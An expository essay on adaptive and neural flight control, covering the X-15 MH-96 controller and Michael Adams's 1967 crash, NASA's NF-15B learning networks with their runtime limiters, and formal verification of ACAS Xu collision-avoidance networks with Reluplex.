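The right gain depends on the density of the air. In dense air a small movement of the control surfaces turns the plane sharply, while at the edge of space the surfaces have almost no effect. Suppose the controller makes its corrections in separate steps, and each degree of surface movement changes the plane's rate of rotation by b degrees per second. Each step then multiplies the error by (1 − gain × b). If b is 1, a gain of 0.5 halves the error at each step. A gain of 2 reverses the error without shrinking it, so the plane keeps oscillating, and a higher gain makes the oscillation grow. The critical gain, at which the oscillation stops dying out, is therefore 2/b. In air so thin that b is only 0.1, the critical gain is 20.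 The real controller worked continuously, and its oscillations came from lags in the electronics and hydraulics, but its critical gain also rose as the surfaces lost their effect.

The designers wanted the gain as close to critical as possible, because a higher gain makes the plane follow the model more closely. They could have set it from measurements of speed and altitude. Instead, as NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, they had the controller raise the gain until the system began to oscillate. An electronic filter picked out the part of the control signal near the frequency at which this would happen. That frequency was above the plane's natural frequency and below those at which its structure would vibrate. The controller then compared the strength of the filtered signal with a preset level:

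y = |filtered signal| − preset level

The gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive. The designers set a maximum and a minimum gain, and the plane still handled acceptably at the minimum.

This rule is weak because it relies on a single symptom. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), explain that turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some of the monitored frequency, so they can lower a gain that was not too high. A very large signal drives the electronics to their limit, which hides the oscillation and lets the gain climb past its critical value. Slack in the mechanical linkage caused a similar problem when the plane returned from high altitude. The control surfaces regained their effect, but the gain stayed at its maximum until a disturbance was large enough to take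 up the slack and produce an oscillation.

### The record before the accident

The MH-96 first flew in December 1961 and made 65 flights, one of which reached an altitude of 108 kilometres. NASA's 1971 report lists ten component failures during these flights, and pilots noticed only one of them. Each damping channel had a duplicate, and if one failed, the gain of the other could rise to compensate. This made the plane more reliable but also hid its condition from the pilot.

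Pilots gave the adaptive X-15 similar handling ratings to the other two, whose gains did not adjust themselves, for most phases of flight, but the adaptive plane's MH-96 controller was better in thin air. During the return to the atmosphere, its high gain damped the plane's swings before the air became dense, after which their frequency changed too quickly for a pilot to counter them easily by hand. An X-15 pilot wrote in an appendix to the report that the adaptive plane was "vastly superior" in space and during re-entry, and that it left him time for sightseeing. In a simulator, engineers altered the plane's stability until it was impossible to control without assistance, but its handling was still acceptable with the MH-96 on.

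Pilots had mixed feelings about the system. According to Thompson and Welsh, those new to it tended to distrust it, and even experienced ones worried about how much authority it had over the controls. In a conventional plane, the force and position of the stick change as the plane slows, which warns the pilot, but the adaptive plane felt completely solid until the pilot lost control. Thompson and Welsh attribute the lack of warning to the stick's setting a rate of rotation. A fixed-gain controller can also work this way, so the problem is not caused by adaptation itself.

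Two earlier flights had given a more serious warning. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and they could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. On both flights, with the pitch gain at its maximum, pitch corrections used up all the available movement and the pilot briefly lost roll control. According to the 1971 report, a rather modest stick movement set off one of these incidents.

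### The flight of 15 November 1967

The X-15 programme's only fatal accident killed Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the timing of events to the second, and Thompson and Welsh describe what the controller was doing.

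A B-52 bomber released the plane at an altitude of about 14 kilometres, with everything working normally. One minute later, at about 27 kilometres, a motor in one of the wingtip experiments began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the plane's systems. The noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains below their critical values.

Lower gains would have mattered little in dense air, but the gain also controlled the small rockets that steer the plane where the air is too thin for its control surfaces to work. To save fuel, these rockets switched on when the average gain reached the 90% level and off when it fell to 60%, because a high gain normally meant thin air. With the gain too low, the automatic rockets were off for most of the time that Adams needed them. No instrument showed him this, and the rockets happened to come back on just before several of his planned manoeuvres, so the plane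 responded as he expected.

Adams had already reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments. While rocking the wings for an experiment, he banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. The plane peaked at about 80 kilometres, 2 minutes and 44 seconds after launch. Fourteen seconds later he switched to a separate stick that fired the steering rockets directly. He apparently misread his main attitude indicator, which had two display modes, and turned the nose further off course. The automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at about 70 kilometres and close to five times the speed of sound.

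During the spin, Adams's large stick movements and the plane's fast rotation masked the signals that normally reduced the gain, and all the gains rose to their maximum. To make matters worse, a safety circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope also responded to very rapid yaw, and it switched off the yaw damping without alerting the pilot.

The plane came out of the spin at an altitude of about 37 kilometres, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, with the pitch gain far too high for the thickening air, the tail surfaces began to sweep back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed. Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll. The gain did not come down, and 17 seconds after the oscillation began, the plane started to break up.

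Adams could have lowered the gain by hand or disengaged the MH-96. But he had no indication that the controller was at fault, and the plane was throwing him around violently. He was much like Wiener's patient, who had sound muscles but received no signals from his limbs.

### Accounts of the cause

Control engineers often use the crash as a warning about adaptive systems. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) cites it as an example of the disastrous consequences of flying such controllers without proof that they are stable. The engineers and psychologists who studied the accident for NASA attributed it to a wider range of causes.

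Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptation was not the sole cause but "cannot be absolved". Faster tail surfaces, or separate ones for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation, but the adaptive feature was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. They judged that the system worked as designed, but that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions and pilot responses.

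Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the arcing motor, which managers had not required anyone to test under high-altitude conditions. They also blame the plane's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to the malfunctions. They think he would very likely have survived if ground control had abandoned the mission when the malfunctions first appeared. But they attribute the plane's destruction to structural loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 induced. They list the design of the MH-96's adaptive gain and the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as contributing factors. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

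NASA (2015) gives a similar account in an article based on interviews with the engineer Jeb Orr. An electrical problem started the accident, and the oscillation prevented the plane from recovering in pitch. Orr says that such apparently harmless anomalies caused an accident when combined with other failures. These later analyses therefore conclude that adaptation contributed to the loss of the plane but did not cause it alone. The gain rule set the gain too low in space, which kept the steering rockets off, and too high on the way down, which shook the plane apart.

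Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give a different explanation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008). They built a computer model of the plane and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and fell into a spin. The gain signal also oscillated. They conclude that the fault changed the plane's behaviour so much that the adaptive gains could not compensate.

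This shows one way the MH-96 could have caused the loss of the plane, but it is weak evidence about what happened. Dydek and his co-authors relied largely on a radio transcript and wrote that no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published plots of such data in 1970. Their account describes low gains and a brief disengagement of the pitch and roll controls, but doesn't mention a lasting loss on one side. The computer model also omits the steering rockets, which were central to the real loss of control. In the simulation, the planned wing-rocking was not excessive and the plane never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did recover.

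The oscillation was predictable. Orr's team analysed it with describing functions, a method from the early twentieth century. The method takes a part whose response is not proportional to its input, such as a tail surface that can only move so fast, and replaces it with an approximate gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. Engineers can then calculate whether an oscillation of a given size will sustain itself. Orr thinks that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case. Engineers therefore had to be able to read the MH-96's rule and also work out what it would do when the surfaces could not keep up.

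### A controller with a stability proof

Since 1970, control theorists have concentrated on adaptive rules whose stability they can prove in advance. The simplest example adjusts one number and makes a plane follow a reference model, as the MH-96 tried to do. Let x be the plane's pitch rate and u the effect of the controls:

dx/dt = ax + u

The constant a describes how the plane behaves without any control, and the designer does not know its value. If a is positive, a small deviation grows by itself. The designer wants the plane to follow a model with output m and pilot command r:

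dm/dt = −2m + 2r

This model has the same half-second time constant as the MH-96's in pitch. Now let the controller apply

u = −kx + 2r

If k equals a + 2, the unknown a cancels out and the plane obeys the same equation as the model. Since nobody knows a, the controller has to adjust k during flight. Let e = x − m be the tracking error and δ = k − (a + 2) the error in the controller's setting. Subtracting the model's equation from the plane's gives

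de/dt = −2e − δx

The next step is to combine the two errors into one quantity that is never negative:

V = e²/2 + δ²/(2γ)

The positive number γ sets how fast k adapts. V is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and it works rather like a measure of energy. If it can never increase, neither error can grow beyond a limit set at the start. Because a is constant, δ changes at the same rate as k, so

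dV/dt = −2e² − δxe + (δ/γ)(dk/dt)

The middle term is a problem because it can be positive. But if the designer chooses the update law

dk/dt = γxe

the last term becomes δxe and cancels it, leaving

dV/dt = −2e²

which is never positive. The controller does not need to know a or δ to apply this law, only x and e, both of which it can measure or calculate. The law also makes intuitive sense. If the plane is pitching up faster than the model, x and e are both positive, so k increases and the controls push back harder.

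Suppose a is 1, so the correct k is 3, but the controller starts with k = 0. If the plane starts in step with the model and γ is 1, V starts at 3²/2 = 4.5. Since e²/2 can never exceed 4.5, the tracking error e never exceeds 3 degrees per second. With γ = 9, the limit is 1 degree per second. If the pilot's commands stay within some fixed range, the error also shrinks towards zero. This is because the total of 2e² over all time cannot exceed the starting value of V, and e cannot rise and fall fast enough for large errors to keep recurring within that total.

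The proof covers every path that k can take under the update law, so the result holds whether or not a person can follow the changes. This answers the claim that people cannot control a system whose behaviour changes faster than they can inspect it.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof does not show that k will reach its correct value, and the tracking can look perfect while k is still wrong. If the pilot gives no command and the plane stops rotating, x and e are both zero and k stops changing. In the example above, k might stop at 0.5, which would leave the plane steady but unstable. The next gust would start a growing deviation, and k would have to adapt further to stop it.

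The proof also depends on its assumptions, including that a is constant, that the measurements are exact, and that the controls act immediately and without limit. A steady outside disturbance w, for example, changes the result to

dV/dt = −2e² + ew

This can be positive when e is small, so V may increase and k may drift further and further from its correct value.

Limits on the controls are a more basic problem. Suppose again that a is 1, but that u cannot go beyond 5 in either direction. If x reaches 6, then even with the controls fully opposing it, dx/dt is 6 − 5 = 1, so the deviation keeps growing and no update law can stop it. For an unstable aircraft with limited controls, a guarantee can therefore cover only a limited range of conditions. The update law can also do harm here, because it keeps changing k in response to an error that no value of k can correct.

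### The redesigned X-15 controller

Dydek and colleagues designed a modern controller for their simulated X-15 with these problems in mind. It combines a conventional controller, tuned for ten points along the planned flight path, with an adaptive part that makes up for lost control effectiveness. The controller estimates how much of the tracking error comes from control surfaces reaching their limits and adapts only to the rest. If the adaptive settings grow beyond a preset size, an extra term in the update law pulls them back.

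They tested the new controller with the same 80% loss under which their simulated MH-96 had failed. It completed the flight and followed the planned path about as well as it did without the fault. But the controls were at or near their limits for significant periods. The damaged surface had the equivalent of only 6 degrees of movement in each direction, down from 30.

This is a clear improvement in the simulated case, but it does not support the claim, made in both the 2008 paper and Dydek's thesis, that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. The test covered one typical high-altitude flight and one fault, of the kind the new controller was built to handle. A simple automatic controller stood in for the pilot, so the simulation could not include a pilot misreading an instrument. It also ignored sensor dynamics. Most importantly, the paper gives a limit on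 how far the tail surfaces can move but none on how fast, and the real surfaces reached their maximum speed in the final dive. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later version of the work, likewise describes a controller that allows for limits on how far the surfaces can move.

In his thesis, Dydek was more cautious about adaptive control in general. Engineers normally certify a flight controller by calculating its margins, such as how much extra gain or delay it can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The standard calculations do not apply while a controller is adapting, and Dydek called the lack of guaranteed margins the chief practical obstacle to using adaptive controllers in aircraft and spacecraft. He proposed ways to calculate comparable margins numerically.

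NASA took a more limited approach for its Space Launch System, a large rocket for carrying astronauts into deep space. According to NASA's 2015 article, the design uses ideas from the X-15, but a fixed-gain controller still handles the basic steering. The adaptive part increases the controller's response when the tracking error becomes too large and reduces it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013, engineers tested a prototype on an F/A-18 jet by flying more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's behaviour under normal and extreme conditions.

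## NASA's F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight

In 2006, seven years before the F/A-18 flights, two NASA test pilots flew an F-15 fighter whose neural networks changed their own weights 80 times a second. The flights were a very direct test of whether people can control a network that learns in use. A learning rule set the weights, and nobody on board or on the ground could check one set before the next replaced it.

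The plane, the NF-15B, was a heavily modified early F-15 with an extra pair of small wings, called canards, ahead of the main ones. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the two pilots and their engineers (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) note that pilots who have landed severely damaged planes have usually been both very skilled and very lucky. NASA wanted to make skill and luck less necessary by building a controller that could keep a damaged plane flyable without any information about what had broken.

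### How the networks fitted into the controller

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a mostly conventional controller. As in the MH-96, a reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into the desired rotation. The next step, dynamic inversion, used a simplified description of the plane to calculate which positions of the control surfaces would produce that rotation. This reverses an ordinary simulation, which calculates the rotation from the positions.

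Suppose one degree of surface movement normally changes the pitch rate by 2 degrees per second each second. If the reference model specifies a change of 6, the inversion moves the surfaces by 3 degrees. If damage has halved the surfaces' effect, the pitch rate changes by only 3, and an error builds up. A conventional feedback controller corrected such errors using their present size, accumulated total and rate of change. It could handle moderate errors, and the neural networks were meant to handle large ones.

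There were three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, and each added a correction to the command for its axis:

correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

The w values are the weights and the b values are inputs, such as the command in each axis, the tracking error, the angle of the wing to the airflow, and a constant. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, lists 6 inputs for roll, 7 for pitch and 10 for yaw, which makes 23 weights in all. The networks had no hidden layers and did nothing further to the sum, so in form they were closer to Samuel's 16-term checkers score than to the networks behind a chatbot.

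An engineer could therefore say what each weight did. Changing the weight on a tracking error had the same effect as changing a gain in the conventional controller. In the pitch network, a weight on the roll command linked pitch to roll, a connection that a plane with damage on one side may need.

### The learning rule

At each step of 0.0125 seconds, the rule changed every weight by

Δw = −G · (Z·b + L·|Z|·w) · Δt

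The learning signal Z combines the tracking error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The product Z·b is large when the error and an input are large at the same time, so the rule mostly adjusts the weights on inputs that accompany the error. G sets the speed of learning, and Δt is the length of the step.

If Z = 3, b = 0.5, G = 2 and the weight starts at zero, the first step changes the weight by −2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.0125 = −0.0375. Without the term containing L, ten such steps would take the weight to −0.375 in an eighth of a second, and a persistent error would keep changing it indefinitely. The L term pulls the weight back towards zero, more strongly as the weight grows. If L is 0.5, the two terms cancel when 1.5 + 1.5w = 0, so the weight stops at −1. This prevents the drift that a steady disturbance could cause in the simple adaptive controller above.

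The design also came with a Lyapunov proof, like the one worked through for that simple controller, that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. But the plane could keep rocking from side to side by a few degrees, which its pilot would want to stop, and the error would still be bounded.

### Limits set before the flights

The engineers did not rely on the proof. They capped the size of each weight and gave the learning rule dead zones, ranges in which errors were too small to cause learning. These were meant to stop the networks from constantly adjusting to the small errors of an undamaged plane. To choose the thresholds, the engineers flew an undamaged plane through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, noted the errors and added 20%. An input whose learning signal reached 5 in the simulator would have a threshold of 6.

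The networks ran on a separate research processor. The flight computers, which had four redundant channels, could disconnect it and return to the conventional controller. One monitor did this when the plane left a preset range of speeds, angles and accelerations. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simulation in which that was not enough. The team made the pitch network suddenly command a full nose-up movement and hold it. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the plane's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

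They therefore added what they called a floating limiter, which kept the aircraft to about 2.3 g in the same simulated failure. The limiter surrounded each network's command with a window that slowly followed it. The command could change at any speed within the window, so the network could make small corrections quickly and large ones slowly. If the command kept moving fast in one direction and reached the edge, the limiter slowed it to the window's speed and stopped the learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the flight computers disconnected the networks.

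The weights were updated eight times in a tenth of a second, so this runtime monitor worked nearly as fast as the network learned. The people involved worked more slowly. The pilot had three ways to switch the system off, and engineers in the control room could follow trends in the weights over several seconds on live charts. According to *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, the only safety disengagements in flight followed very aggressive stick movements. Bomben and colleagues planned manoeuvres that would keep structural loads below 70% of the design limit, but the load on the ailerons sometimes reached 84%.

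### A frozen tail surface

The engineers' software froze the left half of the F-15's horizontal tail in flight. The plane normally moves the two halves together to pitch and in opposite directions to roll. With the left half frozen, pulling the stick back produced only half the usual pitching force, and the plane rolled more than it pitched.

The pilots then had to hold a precise position beside an F/A-18, move away from it and return quickly. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to judge how much effort a task takes. It runs from 1, for excellent, to 10, for uncontrollable. Ratings below 4 count as satisfactory, and a 7 falls in the worst of three levels. Both pilots gave the undamaged plane a 2 for precise tracking. With the failure, their ratings were as follows:

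| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from neutral | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's ratings show a modest benefit. With the surface frozen 2 degrees from neutral, he found that the networks made the plane less sluggish, and he could no longer feel the coupling between pitch and roll. The measurements were consistent with his impressions. The plane's natural pitching frequency rose by nearly half, and the networks reduced the unwanted roll at that frequency by about 30%.

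Pilot B, however, met pilot-induced oscillations in roll on two of his three flights with the networks on. In these oscillations, the pilot's corrections arrive late and amplify the movement they are meant to stop. Once the plane had steadied, the three frozen positions gave almost the same response to small movements of the stick, so a worse failure cannot explain the oscillations. The networks made what was practically the same damaged plane handle differently on each of the three flights.

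The pilots also learned to compensate for the failure, which made the comparison less clear than the engineers had hoped. Without the networks, Pilot A's rating of the failure improved from 5 on his first attempt to 3 on a later flight. Both pilots had begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, which left less for the networks to improve. It also mixed up the signals the networks learned from, because pitching and rolling now tended to occur together.

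### Tracing the oscillation to one weight

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of each flight and held them constant in a mathematical model of the plane. They could then change one weight and recalculate the plane's response. The two flights with oscillations stood out immediately because the response to the roll stick was nothing like a normal aircraft's.

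A weight called WQ4, through which the pitch network responded to roll commands, was by far the largest contributor to the damaged roll response. It had reached 0.33 on the flight examined. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look much more normal but also brought back some of the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled. The network had adapted the weight to reduce that pitching, and this damaged the roll response as a side effect.

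Another weight, WP1 in the roll network, could have corrected the problem. It adjusted the strength of the response to the pilot's roll command. WP1 was −0.15 on this flight, and when the engineers moved it to its limit of −0.50 in the model, the roll response returned to what they wanted, with no apparent drawback. On the flight with the surface 4 degrees from neutral, WP1 did offset the effect of WQ4, and Pilot B had no oscillation.

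WP1 had not adapted because its dead zone blocked learning whenever errors were below a threshold, which the engineers had based on the errors of an undamaged plane. Holding formation is mainly a pitching task, and the roll errors stayed below the threshold even while the plane was oscillating in roll. The dead zone was meant to prevent too much learning, but it also blocked the learning that would have stopped the oscillation, while WQ4 could still change.

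The flights fully support the premise about speed, since nobody could have stepped in between two updates and the engineers worked out what had happened only afterwards. But it does not follow that people cannot control such a system. The weights and commands stayed within limits chosen beforehand, the pilot could switch the networks off, and the engineers could later identify the faulty weight and the missing remedy. The limits bounded the harm that learning could do, but the networks sometimes made the plane handle worse within them.

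### A less stable plane

The networks did better when the engineers made the plane less stable. The canards normally moved with the angle of the airflow, which kept the plane steady. The engineers changed the strength of that connection to imitate a loss of stability. At the most extreme setting they flew, the plane without adaptation was close to the point where disturbances no longer die out.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how close the plane was to instability. At the second most extreme setting, the plane without adaptation would have become unstable if the control loop had lost 18% of its strength. With the networks on, the loop could lose 44% before the plane became unstable. The phase margin, which expresses the tolerance for extra lag as an angle, rose from 17 to 46 degrees.

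These figures assume the weights stayed constant at their average values, but some of them never settled. The pilot ended each series of manoeuvres by moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, until the plane could no longer keep up. The networks responded to the resulting errors as if something were wrong with the plane. When the pilot repeated the exercise, the weights changed again and one reached its cap. The plane now followed the reference model more closely, but the control loop had become stronger, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and might eventually have made the structure vibrate. Unlike the MH-96, which monitored oscillations directly, the learning rule measured only tracking error, so it could not detect the loss of margin until oscillations began.

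### The redesigned networks

Burken and colleagues, who flew an improved version and reported on it in 2009, found a deeper flaw in the original. Some of the networks' inputs included the output of the conventional feedback controller, which the flight computer calculated from the tracking error. The learning signal Z came from the same error. For such an input, Z·b in the learning rule was therefore roughly the error squared, which is positive whatever the error's sign, so the weight tended to grow in only one direction.

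This was dangerous because a network's correction took four or five steps, about a twentieth of a second, to reach the flight computer. Every sharp stick movement therefore produced a brief error that no weight could remove, but the weights grew anyway. If they grew large enough, the plane would begin to oscillate, which would produce more error and make the weights grow faster. The large dead zones and the caps on the weights had been used to contain this growth. But the dead zones were hard to coordinate because each of the 23 inputs had its own, so some weights could adapt while others in the same axis could not.

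The new version used different inputs and only one dead zone per axis, which for roll was an error of 2 degrees per second. It added sideslip, the plane's sideways movement through the air, to the signals for yaw. It also slowed the learning during vigorous manoeuvres:

G′ = G / (1 + bᵀRb)

Here bᵀRb is a weighted sum of the squared inputs, and R holds the weightings the designers chose. When that sum is 3, the networks learn at a quarter of their normal speed. Finally, each weight shrank by a small fraction at every step, so a weight that no longer reduced any error decayed toward zero. If the fraction were 1%, such a weight would lose more than half its value in a second.

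With the tail surface frozen at neutral, the pilots banked the plane from side to side. The largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the old networks, and 7 with the new ones. In formation flight, the ratings averaged 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old networks and 3 with the new. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The reported comparison also covers all the changes at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

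The redesign shows that people could correct how the machine learned, but it took them years, and they had a plane that could return safely to its conventional controller after every surprise. Bomben and colleagues had already noted that the amount of tuning the original system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". If a learning controller works only after engineers have tuned it to particular failures, there is much less reason to let it learn.

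### Learned flight control in 2026

Neural networks now fly small drones very well, but most do not learn while flying. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers typically train such controllers in simulation and keep them fixed in use. The paper's own 192-gram, four-rotor drone is an exception.

The drone's control network has two inner layers of 256 units each, with 65,536 weights between them. A second network learns the difference between how a simple physical model predicts the drone will move and how it actually moves. A workstation on the ground retrains the control network in a simulation that includes this correction, starting from states the drone has just been in. Each round of retraining takes about 9 seconds. Meanwhile, the drone keeps flying with the previous version of the control network, which issues 50 commands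 a second.

After each round, the system also adjusts how fast the drone flies the same path. It raises the speed if the predicted distance from the path is below a threshold (35 centimetres in the simulated tests) and lowers it if the distance is above that. The drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. When the researchers clipped its propellers and added a 60-gram load, a single round of learning restored most of the accuracy it had suddenly lost.

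The caps on thrust and rotation rate are absolute, and the drone ended up flying at its rotation cap of 6 radians per second, or nearly one full turn per second. The distance threshold is only a penalty in the calculation, based on a learned prediction, so it discourages large errors without ruling them out. The drone also flew in a laboratory where cameras tracked its position with little delay, and Ren and colleagues say the method assumes accurate tracking.

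Like the Loihi 2 system, other designs restrict what may change in flight. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a drone that uses a neural network to predict its own motion and adapts only 100 parameters, equal to about 1% of the network's weights. The researchers tested it with a load that increased its mass by 35%. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) explains that another method, Neural-Fly, learns a set of basic wind effects beforehand and uses them to adapt rapidly in the air. All these results come from small drones, so they provide little evidence about whether a crewed aircraft could use similar learning and satisfy the certification rules.

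### From 23 weights to billions

The F-15's engineers could trace an oscillation to one weight because they had designed the networks to make that possible. The full version of this type of network also has weights for products of its inputs, so it has eight weights with three inputs and 1,024 with ten. NASA left out the products, partly to make the effect of each input easier to analyse.

Even so, no single weight explained the results. WQ4 caused trouble only when WP1 was too small to offset it, so the engineers had to consider the two together. A computer can test all 253 pairs among 23 weights, but a network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take some 16,000 years to test at a million per second. A list of pairs would not explain much either, since the effect of a weight in a layered network depends on many others, and few weights have a function that anyone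 can identify. The weight-by-weight explanation is therefore poor evidence that people could diagnose a large network in the same way.

The floating limiter is better evidence because it did not use the networks' weights. It monitored three commands, one for each axis, and would have worked the same way with networks of 23 billion weights. But the engineers had to know how many g the plane and its pilot could withstand. For a network that produces text, it is much harder to decide what to measure and what limit to set.

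## Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

The F-15's limiter worked by restricting the networks' commands, without anyone having to predict them. With a frozen network, engineers can sometimes go further and prove before release that it will never give a particular wrong answer. In the best-known example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several such claims about prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

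### The networks and one of their properties

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

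Engineers had tested this kind of system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so there are always untested cases between the tested ones.

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked is easy to put in plain words. If another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As an input-output condition, it reads:

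If
- 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians, where 0 is straight ahead
- relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) is head-on
- own speed ≥ 980 and other aircraft's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

then at least one other score < the score for "clear of conflict".

The condition does not mention the weights, so its authors did not need to understand them.

### How a verifier works

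A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated ranges that breaks the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The difficulty comes from the function each unit applies to its weighted sum. Here it is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each unit therefore has two cases, and its output is a linear formula in both. If the case for every unit were fixed, the whole network would reduce to linear formulas that standard methods could search quickly. But 300 units with two cases each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

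Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations. It starts with a trial solution in which some units break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Each split narrows the range of values that other units can take. After the program had split about 10% of the units, the rest often had only one possible case left.

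Another approach is to calculate bounds on all the outputs at once. A network with one input and two hidden units, adapted from a small example in the same paper, shows how the two approaches differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Interval bounds track the range of possible values through the network. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it does not show whether the specification holds, because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is loose because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

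Splitting on the sign of x proves the property, with 0.5 to spare. If x is zero or positive, h₁ equals x and h₂ is zero, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −x, so y is again at most 1. Most current verifiers combine the two methods by calculating bounds, usually tighter than these intervals, and splitting a case only if its bounds are too loose to give an answer.

### The results of 2017

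Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied. This took 7.8 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network. Some of the other nine properties were harder:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
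| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft close, straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

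Reluplex was run on 171 combinations of a property and a network, covering all ten properties. It proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The proofs and counterexamples took about ten days of computing.

The two properties that turned out to be false had different consequences. The 35 networks in the second row were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, so the error was in the specification rather than the networks. The counterexample in the last row exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table. The developers had also seen this disagreement in simulations and planned to correct it by retraining.

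Even the successful proofs cover only the networks' advice, and don't show that the aircraft will miss each other. In the head-on property, the two aircraft are less than a second apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which would make little difference in that time. The proof rules out absurd advice in this encounter, but even the right advice may come too late. Katz and colleagues left for future work the task of verifying that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

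### What NP-completeness means here

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying networks of this kind is an NP-complete problem. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here, the solution would be a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would also give one for every other problem in NP.

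The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the relevant kind is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

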